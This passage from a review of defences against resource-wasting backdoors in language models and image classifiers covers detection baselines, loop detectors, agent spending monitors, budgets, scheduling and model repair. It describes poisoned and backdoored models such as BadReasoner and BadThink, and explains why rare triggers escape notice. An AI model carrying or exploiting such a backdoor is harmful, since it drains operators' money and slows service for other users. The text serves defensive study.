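Someone could adapt a trigger search to look for inputs that make a model use more computation. But models that nobody has tampered with also have inputs that make them write far too much, so finding one wouldn't prove that anybody had planted it.

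There are few direct tests of detectors on cost backdoors. The main experiments on BadReasoner and BadThink don't include any of the tools above. Liu and colleagues trained a style classifier that was only somewhat better than guessing at recognising BadThink's padding. Even this may be too favourable, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of both clean and triggered reasoning, and an operator who doesn't know about the backdoor has no triggered examples to train on.

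Length was a stronger signal. In a comparison on a 14B model, an alarm set at twice the clean median reasoning length would have caught 94% of BadThink runs but only 20% of OverThink runs. However, Liu and colleagues used that threshold to measure the attacks' success, and their figures don't include how many ordinary responses would exceed it.

### The baseline problem

Detecting abnormal energy use requires some idea of what is normal. Cinà and colleagues argue that a client can't know in advance how much energy a network should use. An energy limit doesn't help much either, since the attack can stay below it. Training a clean network for comparison would provide a baseline, but a client who outsourced training to save money is unlikely to pay for a second training run.

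Published figures are a poor substitute because clean networks of the same design can differ widely, as the two ResNet-18 networks described earlier did. Energy use also varies from image to image. In the tests by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, the untampered ResNet-18 had ratios between 85.0% and 88.3% on CIFAR-10. The ratios for triggered images in the backdoored network ranged from 86.2% to 88.3%, so an energy threshold for single images could hardly separate triggered images from normal ones.

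Language models vary much more. In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that about 78% of the responses had fewer than 400 tokens and over 99.7% had fewer than 2,000. An alarm set at 2,000 tokens would have raised few false alarms for those chatbots, but it would go off constantly for a current reasoning model on hard tasks. Even without an attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 25 times as much on command-line tasks as on school arithmetic in the results described earlier. Some of this normal length is unnecessary, because models that have not been attacked also overthink.

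An operator can estimate a baseline from its own records instead. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, do this for agents that carry out business tasks. They split each task into subtasks, use attack-free runs to estimate how many tokens a demanding subtask needs, and add a margin based on how far other tasks departed from that estimate. They note that the margin has no general statistical guarantee.

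The estimate applies only to the model, tools and settings used in those runs, so an operator who changes any of these has to repeat the work. If the model was already wasteful when the operator recorded the runs, the baseline includes that waste.

### One request in 10,000

A rare trigger adds little to the total bill, so it is hard to detect even with a good baseline. If a fraction p of requests contains the trigger and each costs m times the norm, the bill rises by p × (m − 1), according to the damage formula given earlier. With 1 request in 10,000 at 30 times the norm, the rise is 0.29%. Traffic changes by more than that between weekdays and weekends. Even if traffic were steady, chance could hide the increase. If the standard deviation of the cost of a request is three times the average, the average over a million requests varies by about 0.3%.

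Missing such an attack costs the operator little money. If a request normally costs $0.002, the attack adds $5.80 per million requests. However, the attacker could send the triggered requests in a burst and slow down a busy server. The operator would see the slower response times long before any increase in the bill.

If 1 request in 100 contains the trigger, the bill rises by 29%. The triggered requests' share of all spending is:

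p × m / (1 − p + p × m) = 0.30 / 1.29, or about 23%

An operator would probably notice that. The average still doesn't identify the cause, because customers might simply have begun to ask harder questions.

### Alarms on single requests

Monitoring individual requests solves part of this problem. Suppose the operator flags the 1% of requests that use the most computation, which gives 100 alarms out of 10,000 requests. If one request contains the trigger and is among those flagged, the operator catches it, but the other 99 alarms are false. Someone then has to examine all 100 requests, most of which probably came from people with difficult problems.

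A stricter alarm leaves fewer requests to check. Flagging only the 0.1% of requests that use the most computation gives ten alarms, nine of them false. But a triggered request is then more likely to be missed, especially if the model often writes long answers for good reasons.

Grouping requests by account can make the pattern much clearer. Suppose 1,000 accounts send 1,000 requests each, and all 100 triggered requests come from one of them. If the monitor flags the 1% of requests that use the most compute, an ordinary account has about ten alarms and the attacker's has about 109. The attacker's account also uses almost four times as much compute as an ordinary one.

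Grouping requests by task type helps when the trigger appears in only one kind of request. If summaries make up 1% of the traffic and include all the triggered requests, a trigger rate of 1 in 10,000 overall is 1 in 100 among summaries. The total cost of summaries then rises by 29%, while the whole bill barely changes.

Neither method works well if honest users on every account trigger the backdoor in many kinds of task. An operator can then compare model versions by randomly sending each request to the old one or the new one. Both get the same mix of users and tasks, so a lasting difference in average computing use must come from the version. The difference still might not be due to tampering, since the developer may have trained the new version to reason for longer.

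Smaller groups also create more work. Their averages vary more by chance, and an operator who checks 1,000 accounts a day with a 1% false alarm rate gets about ten false alarms every day.

### Detecting loops while the model writes

Yu, Liu and colleagues built RecurrentDetector to detect when a language model is repeating itself. For every token, it records which of the model's neurons are active and compares this pattern with the patterns for the other tokens. In normal text, the closest match was about 85% identical on average. Once a model began to loop, the figure rose above 95%, even when details such as file names changed with each repetition.

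The detector starts after 400 tokens. From then on, a small neural network uses the similarities to classify whether the model is looping after every new token. Each check takes 0.36 milliseconds, while the researchers estimate that GPT-4o takes 14 to 25 milliseconds to write a token.

The detector was tested on six open models. The loops came from short, nonsensical inputs that made the models write until they reached a 2,000-token limit.

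| Model | Loops caught | Normal responses wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 100% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 98.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-13B | 97.1% | 3.8% | 96.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 91.6% | 5.2% | 93.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 60.0% | 2.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama2-13B | 50.0% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Average | 82.9% | 2.6% | 95.2% |

The average accuracy of 95.2% makes the detector look more reliable than it was on the two Llama 2 models. On Llama2-13B, it missed half the loops and still scored 95.2%, which implies that only about a tenth of the test responses were loops. A detector that never flagged a loop would have scored about 90%.

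The false alarms would matter more in a real service, where loops are presumably much rarer. Suppose 100 of a million responses are loops and, as in ShareGPT, about 22% of responses are long enough to check. At the average rates in the table, the detector would catch 83 loops and wrongly flag about 5,700 normal responses. Only about one alarm in 70 would be for a real loop, so an operator who stopped the model at each alarm would cut off thousands of useful answers.

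RecurrentDetector needs access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a model can't use it. It is designed for unbounded drift. It seems suited to catching the repetitive output of the models that Gao and colleagues poisoned in 2024, although the RecurrentDetector study didn't test poisoned models. BadReasoner's extra checks and BadThink's fluent filler don't repeat in the same way, and their triggered responses usually end normally.

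### Monitoring agents

Zhang, Xia and colleagues built a monitor for agents that measures how much the prompt grows from one call to the next. It raises an alarm when the growth is very large, either in absolute terms or relative to the first prompt. In 1,050 runs without an attack, it raised two false alarms. Both came from sessions with first prompts so short that ordinary growth was very large relative to them.

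At that rate, if 1 session in 10,000 is under attack and the monitor catches it, the operator gets about 19 false alarms for every real one. That is still a lot, but far fewer than the 99 from flagging the 1% of requests that use the most compute.

The researchers also tested an adjusted rule that removed both false alarms. In replays of recorded attacks, it raised the alarm at call 2.33 on average, after about 5% of the attack's consumption had got through. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also caused no false alarms, but it reacted at call 4.67 on average, after 26% had got through. The adjusted rule's speed advantage is convincing, but its lack of false alarms on normal runs is less convincing because the researchers adjusted it after seeing which runs had caused them.

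Total spend was a weaker signal in the same study, because an alarm set at 10 cents would have missed about a quarter of the attacks that had a price. More generally, costs that are spread out can stay below a fixed threshold.

When cost is measured also affects how much waste a monitor can prevent. Khan tested LiteLLM, a gateway that passes model calls to providers and tracks spending. LiteLLM recorded the cost of a call only after the call returned, so the call that crossed the threshold had already cost money. Software that assembles the prompt can estimate its size before sending it, so a growth monitor can act one call earlier.

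Chen, Lyu and colleagues monitor progress as well as size. Their system looks for identical calls, recurring errors and loops that make no progress. It checks business records, such as the status of an order, to confirm that a subtask is finished, rather than relying on reports from the agent or its tools. The monitor uses fixed rules rather than a second language model, so it adds little overhead. The researchers tested it as part of a larger system that also limits spending.

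This approach suits tasks whose progress leaves a record. An agent that researches an open question may read for an hour without changing anything, and a monitor can't easily distinguish useful reading from waste. Chen, Lyu and colleagues also point out that an agent can finish its task while seemingly normal progress hides the excess computation. If a backdoor made an agent check each result once more, every extra call might differ from the last and the task would keep advancing. A monitor could then detect the waste only by comparing the number of calls with the usual number for that task.

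## Output limits, spending limits and repairing a poisoned model

An operator who caps the computing resources a response or task may use knows the worst case in advance, whether the cause is a hostile prompt, a malicious tool, a poisoned model or a bug. Unlike monitoring, a cap doesn't require telling waste from useful work, but it also stops legitimate work that needs more.

### Limits on one response

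An output budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may write in one response. The serving software ends the response at that point, so the budget works even on a model that has learned not to stop.

If a model normally writes 500 tokens and the operator sets the cap at 4,000, a runaway response can use at most eight times the usual amount. At the GPT-5.4 price of $15 per million output tokens, its output would cost up to 6 cents instead of 0.75 cents. The cap does not prevent waste below it. The 7B model that Yi and colleagues backdoored averaged 458 tokens on school arithmetic instead of 130, so a cap of 4,000 would have made little or no difference.

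A lower cap on output length prevents more waste but also cuts off more legitimate answers. A 2,000-token cap would have affected fewer than 0.3% of responses in the ShareGPT conversations described earlier. But it would have cut off many answers from the released version of DeepSeek-R1-7B, which averaged about 4,000 tokens on harder mathematics problems. An operator can reduce this tradeoff by setting a low cap for summaries and a high one for proofs or programs.

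A reasoning model may hit the cap before it begins its visible answer, and the operator still pays for the tokens. If the software retries up to three times, one request can use 16,000 tokens, or 32 times the normal amount. An output budget therefore also needs a limit on retries.

It also does nothing about the growing history that an agent rereads at every call.

### Limits on a whole session

A session budget limits the tokens, steps, time or money that a whole task may use. The strictest version checks the budget before each call and allows the call only if:

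money already spent + cost of the input + cost of the longest allowed output ≤ session budget

Khan's budget program works on this principle, with the weaknesses described earlier.

The session budget also has to cover the longest output that the output limit allows. With a session budget of 10 cents and an output limit of 16,384 tokens, the software would refuse even the first call, because the longest possible output would cost almost 25 cents at GPT-5.4 prices. An output limit of 4,000 tokens would leave 4 cents for the input.

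Zhang, Xia and colleagues combined their monitor for fast-growing prompts with limits on tokens, tool calls and money. Their spending limit is looser than the rule above, because it lets a call finish and then blocks the next one. One recorded attack ran up a bill of 12.8 cents before a system with a 10-cent limit stopped it.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks at three levels of strictness, and the system stopped all of them at each level. A replay shows when the rules would have intervened, but a recorded attacker can't change tactics in response. The growth monitor reacted first in 40 of the 41 attacks, so the replays provide little evidence of how well the other limits work alone. To test those, the researchers built seven sessions with the limits in mind, and the system stopped each before it had cost more than 10.5 cents. Of 25 live attacks, the system stopped 23, and the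 provider's own limit on input size stopped the other two.

Simple fixed limits did much more harm to legitimate work. In one test, a limit of five tool steps in a row interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows, which each needed 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then changed the rule to account for how the history grew, and it interrupted none of them, although the 10-cent spending limit still stopped seven. They designed the new rule using these same 60 workflows, so it may do less well on others.

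A session budget doesn't limit the number of sessions. If an attacker can reach 10,000 sessions with a budget of 10 cents each, the victim can still lose $1,000. Zhang, Xia and colleagues therefore suggest setting limits at several levels. The provider sets a ceiling for the account, the company divides its budget among applications, and users can set tighter limits for their own tasks. The strictest limit applies, and nobody can raise a limit set at a higher level.

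### Budgets that grow with progress

A fixed budget must be large enough for the longest legitimate task, so it leaves room for waste in all shorter ones. An adaptive budget starts small and allows more spending as the task progresses.

In the version that Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested, an agent starts with 10 cents. Its limit rises to 13 cents after seven of ten milestones and to 16 cents after all ten, which leaves it some money to write the final answer. The software around the model checks the milestones itself and ignores claims of progress from the model or its tools, since a malicious tool could send false ones.

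The researchers ran 24 ordinary workflows on Mistral Small 4, once under this policy and once under a fixed 10-cent limit, with their other limits turned off.

| | Fixed limit of $0.10 | Budget released with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the budget before completion | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average cost per workflow | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Completed when this policy ran first | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
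| Completed when this policy ran second | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The adaptive budget cost more per workflow than the fixed limit but less per success. The total cost divided by the number of completed workflows was about 12 cents with the adaptive budget and 18 cents with the fixed limit, where the total included spending on many tasks that never finished.

The fixed limit did much better when it ran second, probably because the provider had cached parts of the prompts during the first run and charged less for them. The adaptive policy led by only two in those 12 workflows, compared with seven in the other 12. So the harm done by a 10-cent limit depends heavily on how much the provider discounts repeated text.

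The comparison also changes two things at once, because the adaptive policy both released money gradually and allowed up to 16 cents in total. Just as many workflows might have finished under a fixed limit of 16 cents. If so, gradual release would help only under attack, by stopping a session without verified progress at 10 cents instead of 16. This experiment included no attacks, so it doesn't measure that benefit.

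The adaptive policy completed nine of 12 other workflows on a different model. When the researchers replayed the same runs under a fixed 10-cent limit, seven of them still finished. These samples show that a tight fixed limit can interrupt useful work, but they are too small to estimate how often it would do so elsewhere.

An adaptive budget is also a weaker defence against a model that has learned to check every result twice, because the model would still reach its milestones and the software would release the extra money.

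### Shortening the history

A session budget lasts longer if the agent carries less text from one call to the next. Deleting old tool results breaks tasks that depend on them, as described earlier, but short summaries of the facts can replace the results.

In the tests by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, ordinary code wrote these summaries, so they required no extra model calls. On the 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded 10 times with one provider and 11 times with the other, compared with twice with each provider after deletion. Agents that kept the full history did about as well.

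The gap between summaries and deletion is large enough to be convincing even with 12 tasks. How well summaries would work on other tasks is less certain, because the code has to select which facts to keep. Each step of the test tasks produced one record that the agent would need later. In open-ended research, a detail may matter only many steps after the code has dropped it.

### Protecting other users of a shared server

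Spending limits cap the bill, but other users may still have to wait while a server processes an attacker's requests. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the order in which the server answers requests and when it makes a response more likely to end.

PD3F measures each request's running time, memory use, processor load, input length and output length, and compares them with those of past normal requests. Each user has a score that falls after unusually heavy requests and can rise again after ordinary requests or a long wait. The server answers users with high scores first.

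The score also determines a soft limit on the user's output:

soft limit = twice the average output + (score / starting score) × (maximum output − twice the average output)

If the average output is 500 tokens and the maximum is 4,000, a user with the starting score has a soft limit of 4,000 tokens. At half that score, the limit is 2,500, and at zero it is 1,000. Once a response passes its soft limit, the software makes the stop token more likely, especially if the text has begun to repeat itself.

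The researchers tested PD3F on six open models with three kinds of attack, including the poisoned fine-tuning of Gao and colleagues. In most tests, the server completed more than four times as many normal requests per minute with PD3F as when it answered requests in order of arrival. It completed more than twice as many as when it gave each user a turn. The gain of up to 500% reported in the abstract comes from the attack where PD3F helped most.

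Across all requests, throughput rose 2.6-fold on the 8-billion-weight Llama model but only by about 23% on the largest Qwen model, compared with answering requests in order of arrival. The tests ran on local servers with simulated users.

PD3F could also slow a server down when nobody was attacking it. On the 70-billion-weight Llama model, the total time for what appear to be 50 normal requests rose from 79 minutes to 132. The paper describes performance without an attack as similar with and without PD3F. That fits the other five models, which ran between 20% faster and 5% slower with it. A few unusually long responses could explain the Llama result, but an operator would want to repeat the test before installing PD3F.

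The paper also says that PD3F identifies attacks without false positives, but in its results for Mistral 7B, 5–7% of the requests that PD3F flagged as attacks were normal.

Per-user scores work best when the attacker has an account and sends the requests that use excessive computation. If a poisoned web page or a backdoor triggered by a common phrase makes honest users' requests use excessive computation, PD3F would probably lower the victims' scores.

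### Teaching models to reason within a budget

Another approach is to make the model reason less. In their survey, Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe training methods that reward short reasoning and rules that stop a model once it seems sure of its answer. Other methods state a token budget in the prompt or give harder questions a larger budget.

The survey stresses that researchers designed most of these methods to save money on ordinary requests, not to withstand an attacker. A method that shortens the average answer by a third may not shorten the rare answer that runs to the output limit. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction in the BadThink paper, which treats long reasoning as the attacker's aim rather than an inefficiency for the developer to reduce.

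A token budget in the prompt is an instruction that a poisoned model may have learned to ignore. The summarising models that Li, Yang and colleagues poisoned similarly ignored requests for brevity. Software outside the model can end the response even if the model ignores the budget.

Rules that stop the reasoning once the answer has settled should work better against BadReasoner than against BadThink. They could remove many of BadReasoner's redundant checks, which add little after the model has found a solution. BadThink puts its filler before the real reasoning, when there may be no answer yet to detect. These predictions are based on how the attacks work and would need direct tests to confirm them.

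According to the survey, researchers had hardly explored explicit defences for agents, which can waste resources through many short steps. The survey argues that future budgets should cover tool calls and whole conversations as well as the length of each output.

### Repairing a poisoned image classifier

Limits reduce the damage but leave the fault in the weights. To repair their sponge-poisoned networks, Cinà and colleagues trained them further with the sign of the energy term reversed:

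task loss + λ × energy measure

Training now favours fewer firing neurons. The table compares energy ratios, where 1 again means that the chip saves nothing.

| Network and images | Clean | Poisoned | Repaired | Accuracy, poisoned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 90.9% → 90.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 87.9% → 85.5% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 92.9% → 92.7% |
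| VGG16, GTSRB | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 93.2% → 90.3% |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 78.1% → 78.0% |
| VGG16, CelebA | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 79.7% → 78.7% |

The repair worked very well on CelebA, the dataset of face photographs, where it cut VGG16's energy use by 44%, to below that of the clean network. On GTSRB, the road-sign dataset, it removed only about 18% of the energy increase that poisoning had caused in VGG16, and the network's accuracy fell by almost three percentage points.

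The repaired CelebA networks probably use less energy than the clean ones because ordinary training never rewarded the clean networks for producing zeros. Part of the improvement is therefore a saving that a clean network could also have made. Researchers could separate this saving from the effect of the repair by training clean and poisoned networks with the same energy-saving objective and comparing the results.

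The repair also needed about as much training as a new network would. With less training, the repaired networks still used more energy than clean ones or were less accurate. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the victim would be better off discarding the network.

*Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* proposes a different defence, pruning, which removes parts of a network that contribute little to its answers. This suits sponge poisoning because the attack can make many neurons fire weakly, and pruning can remove them. Pruning also saves energy on clean networks, so a fair test would compare pruned poisoned networks with pruned clean ones at the same accuracy.

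### Removing a cost backdoor from a language model

None of the work discussed here demonstrates removing a backdoor that makes a language model waste computation. The closest is *Critical-CoT* (2026), a defence against backdoors that act on a model's reasoning. It fine-tunes the model on examples of recognising suspicious instructions and then ignoring or rejecting them. The paper reports good results on several models without the defender knowing the triggers in advance. A test on backdoors that cause this kind of waste would also need to count tokens, since checking whether a prompt is suspicious uses tokens too.

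Another option is to train the model further on clean examples, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in agents survived it.

Clean training can also damage the model. In the BadReasoner study, models trained on short solutions lost much of their accuracy on harder problems. Token counts alone would make such a repair look very successful, so the test has to include accuracy on hard questions, preferably measured against a trusted version of the model.

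If the poison came from fine-tuning data, the operator can go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and train it again without the suspect examples. The operator doesn't need to find the trigger, but this works only if the earlier model is not poisoned and the operator can identify the bad data.

### Checks before deployment

Reading a random sample of fine-tuning data is unlikely to reveal a small amount of poison. Gao and colleagues needed to poison only 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples to make one model run to its output limit when the trigger was present. A reviewer who reads 100 random examples from such a dataset has about a 10% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Sorting the whole dataset by length would be much more effective, because the poisoned responses are extremely long.

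Detecting subtler poison requires comparing each response with its request. The long summaries that Li, Yang and colleagues used would look normal in a list sorted by length, but would stand out beside a request for a brief summary. A check could compare response lengths within each kind of request.

A developer could also remove all very long training examples, but in the LongWriter experiments, leaving out less than 2% of the data halved the length of the longest outputs the model could write.

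Data checks can't help someone who downloads finished weights. In their deadlock study, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe cloud companies that unknowingly deploy an open model with a backdoor, which the attacker then activates remotely. A developer can reduce this risk by downloading weights from the original publisher and comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the published one. This would reveal a copy edited with a method such as SkipSponge, but it doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker.

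Clients who outsource training can address the model's use of computation in the contract. Cinà and colleagues call for checks on energy use as well as accuracy, but a fixed energy limit is hard to set without a baseline. The contract could instead require the contractor to hand over the training code and records, so that an independent party can repeat part of the work. It could also make the contractor liable if the model later uses far more computation than it did in the acceptance test on the same kinds of task. Liability would help if the acceptance test missed a backdoor, provided the client can prove what caused the extra computation.

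### Official guidance and current practice

OWASP, an open community that publishes software security guidance, lists excessive computing use among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends limits on input size, request rates, running time and the number of queued actions. It also recommends monitoring, access controls and an inventory of the models in use.

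The page lists 15 measures but doesn't explicitly name a limit on output length or a spending limit for a whole session, though its general advice to manage resources could include both. Its definition focuses on applications that let users run too many requests, which fits hostile prompts better than a model that wastes computation on normal ones. The 2025 list covers poisoned data and models under a separate heading. OWASP's *Input threats*, from its broader AI security guide, also places resource exhaustion among attacks that arrive through the input. To guard against trained-in waste, a developer therefore has to combine advice from different places.

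OWASP's 2026 list came out in August. Unbounded consumption is now sixth, up from tenth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The security company Invicti says in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the revised entry puts more emphasis on reasoning models and on attacks that cost the victim far more than the attacker.

OWASP (2026) says the new ranking draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. The higher position therefore reflects greater concern about the whole category, which in the 2025 edition also included the theft of models through repeated queries. It doesn't show that attackers have begun to poison models to waste computation.

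The new edition also links its entries to guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Alongside the list, OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, which deals with enforcing limits on agents while they run. This standard comes closer to a session budget than advice about single requests does.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public repositories for tool servers and related connection software, looking for signs of limits on tokens, request rates, tool calls or spending. Only 71 repositories, or 1.9%, showed any. Of these, 67 showed one kind of limit and four showed two or three.

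The search matched patterns in the code, and the researchers checked samples of the results by hand. All 20 positive cases they sampled contained a safeguard, and none of the 20 negative cases did. The search couldn't detect limits that a company sets elsewhere, for example in a gateway between the agent and its tools.

More importantly, these repositories are mostly the wrong place to look for a spending limit. Zhang, Xia and colleagues argue that the software running the agent should enforce budgets, because only that software has information about the task, the money available and whether the model is about to make another call. A tool server without a spending limit may serve an agent that has one, and the three agent frameworks mentioned earlier all limit the number of steps. The scan shows that tool developers rarely add safeguards, but it doesn't show that 98% of agents run without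 them. Khan's catalogue, which has many entries about missing budget controls, gives more direct evidence about agents.
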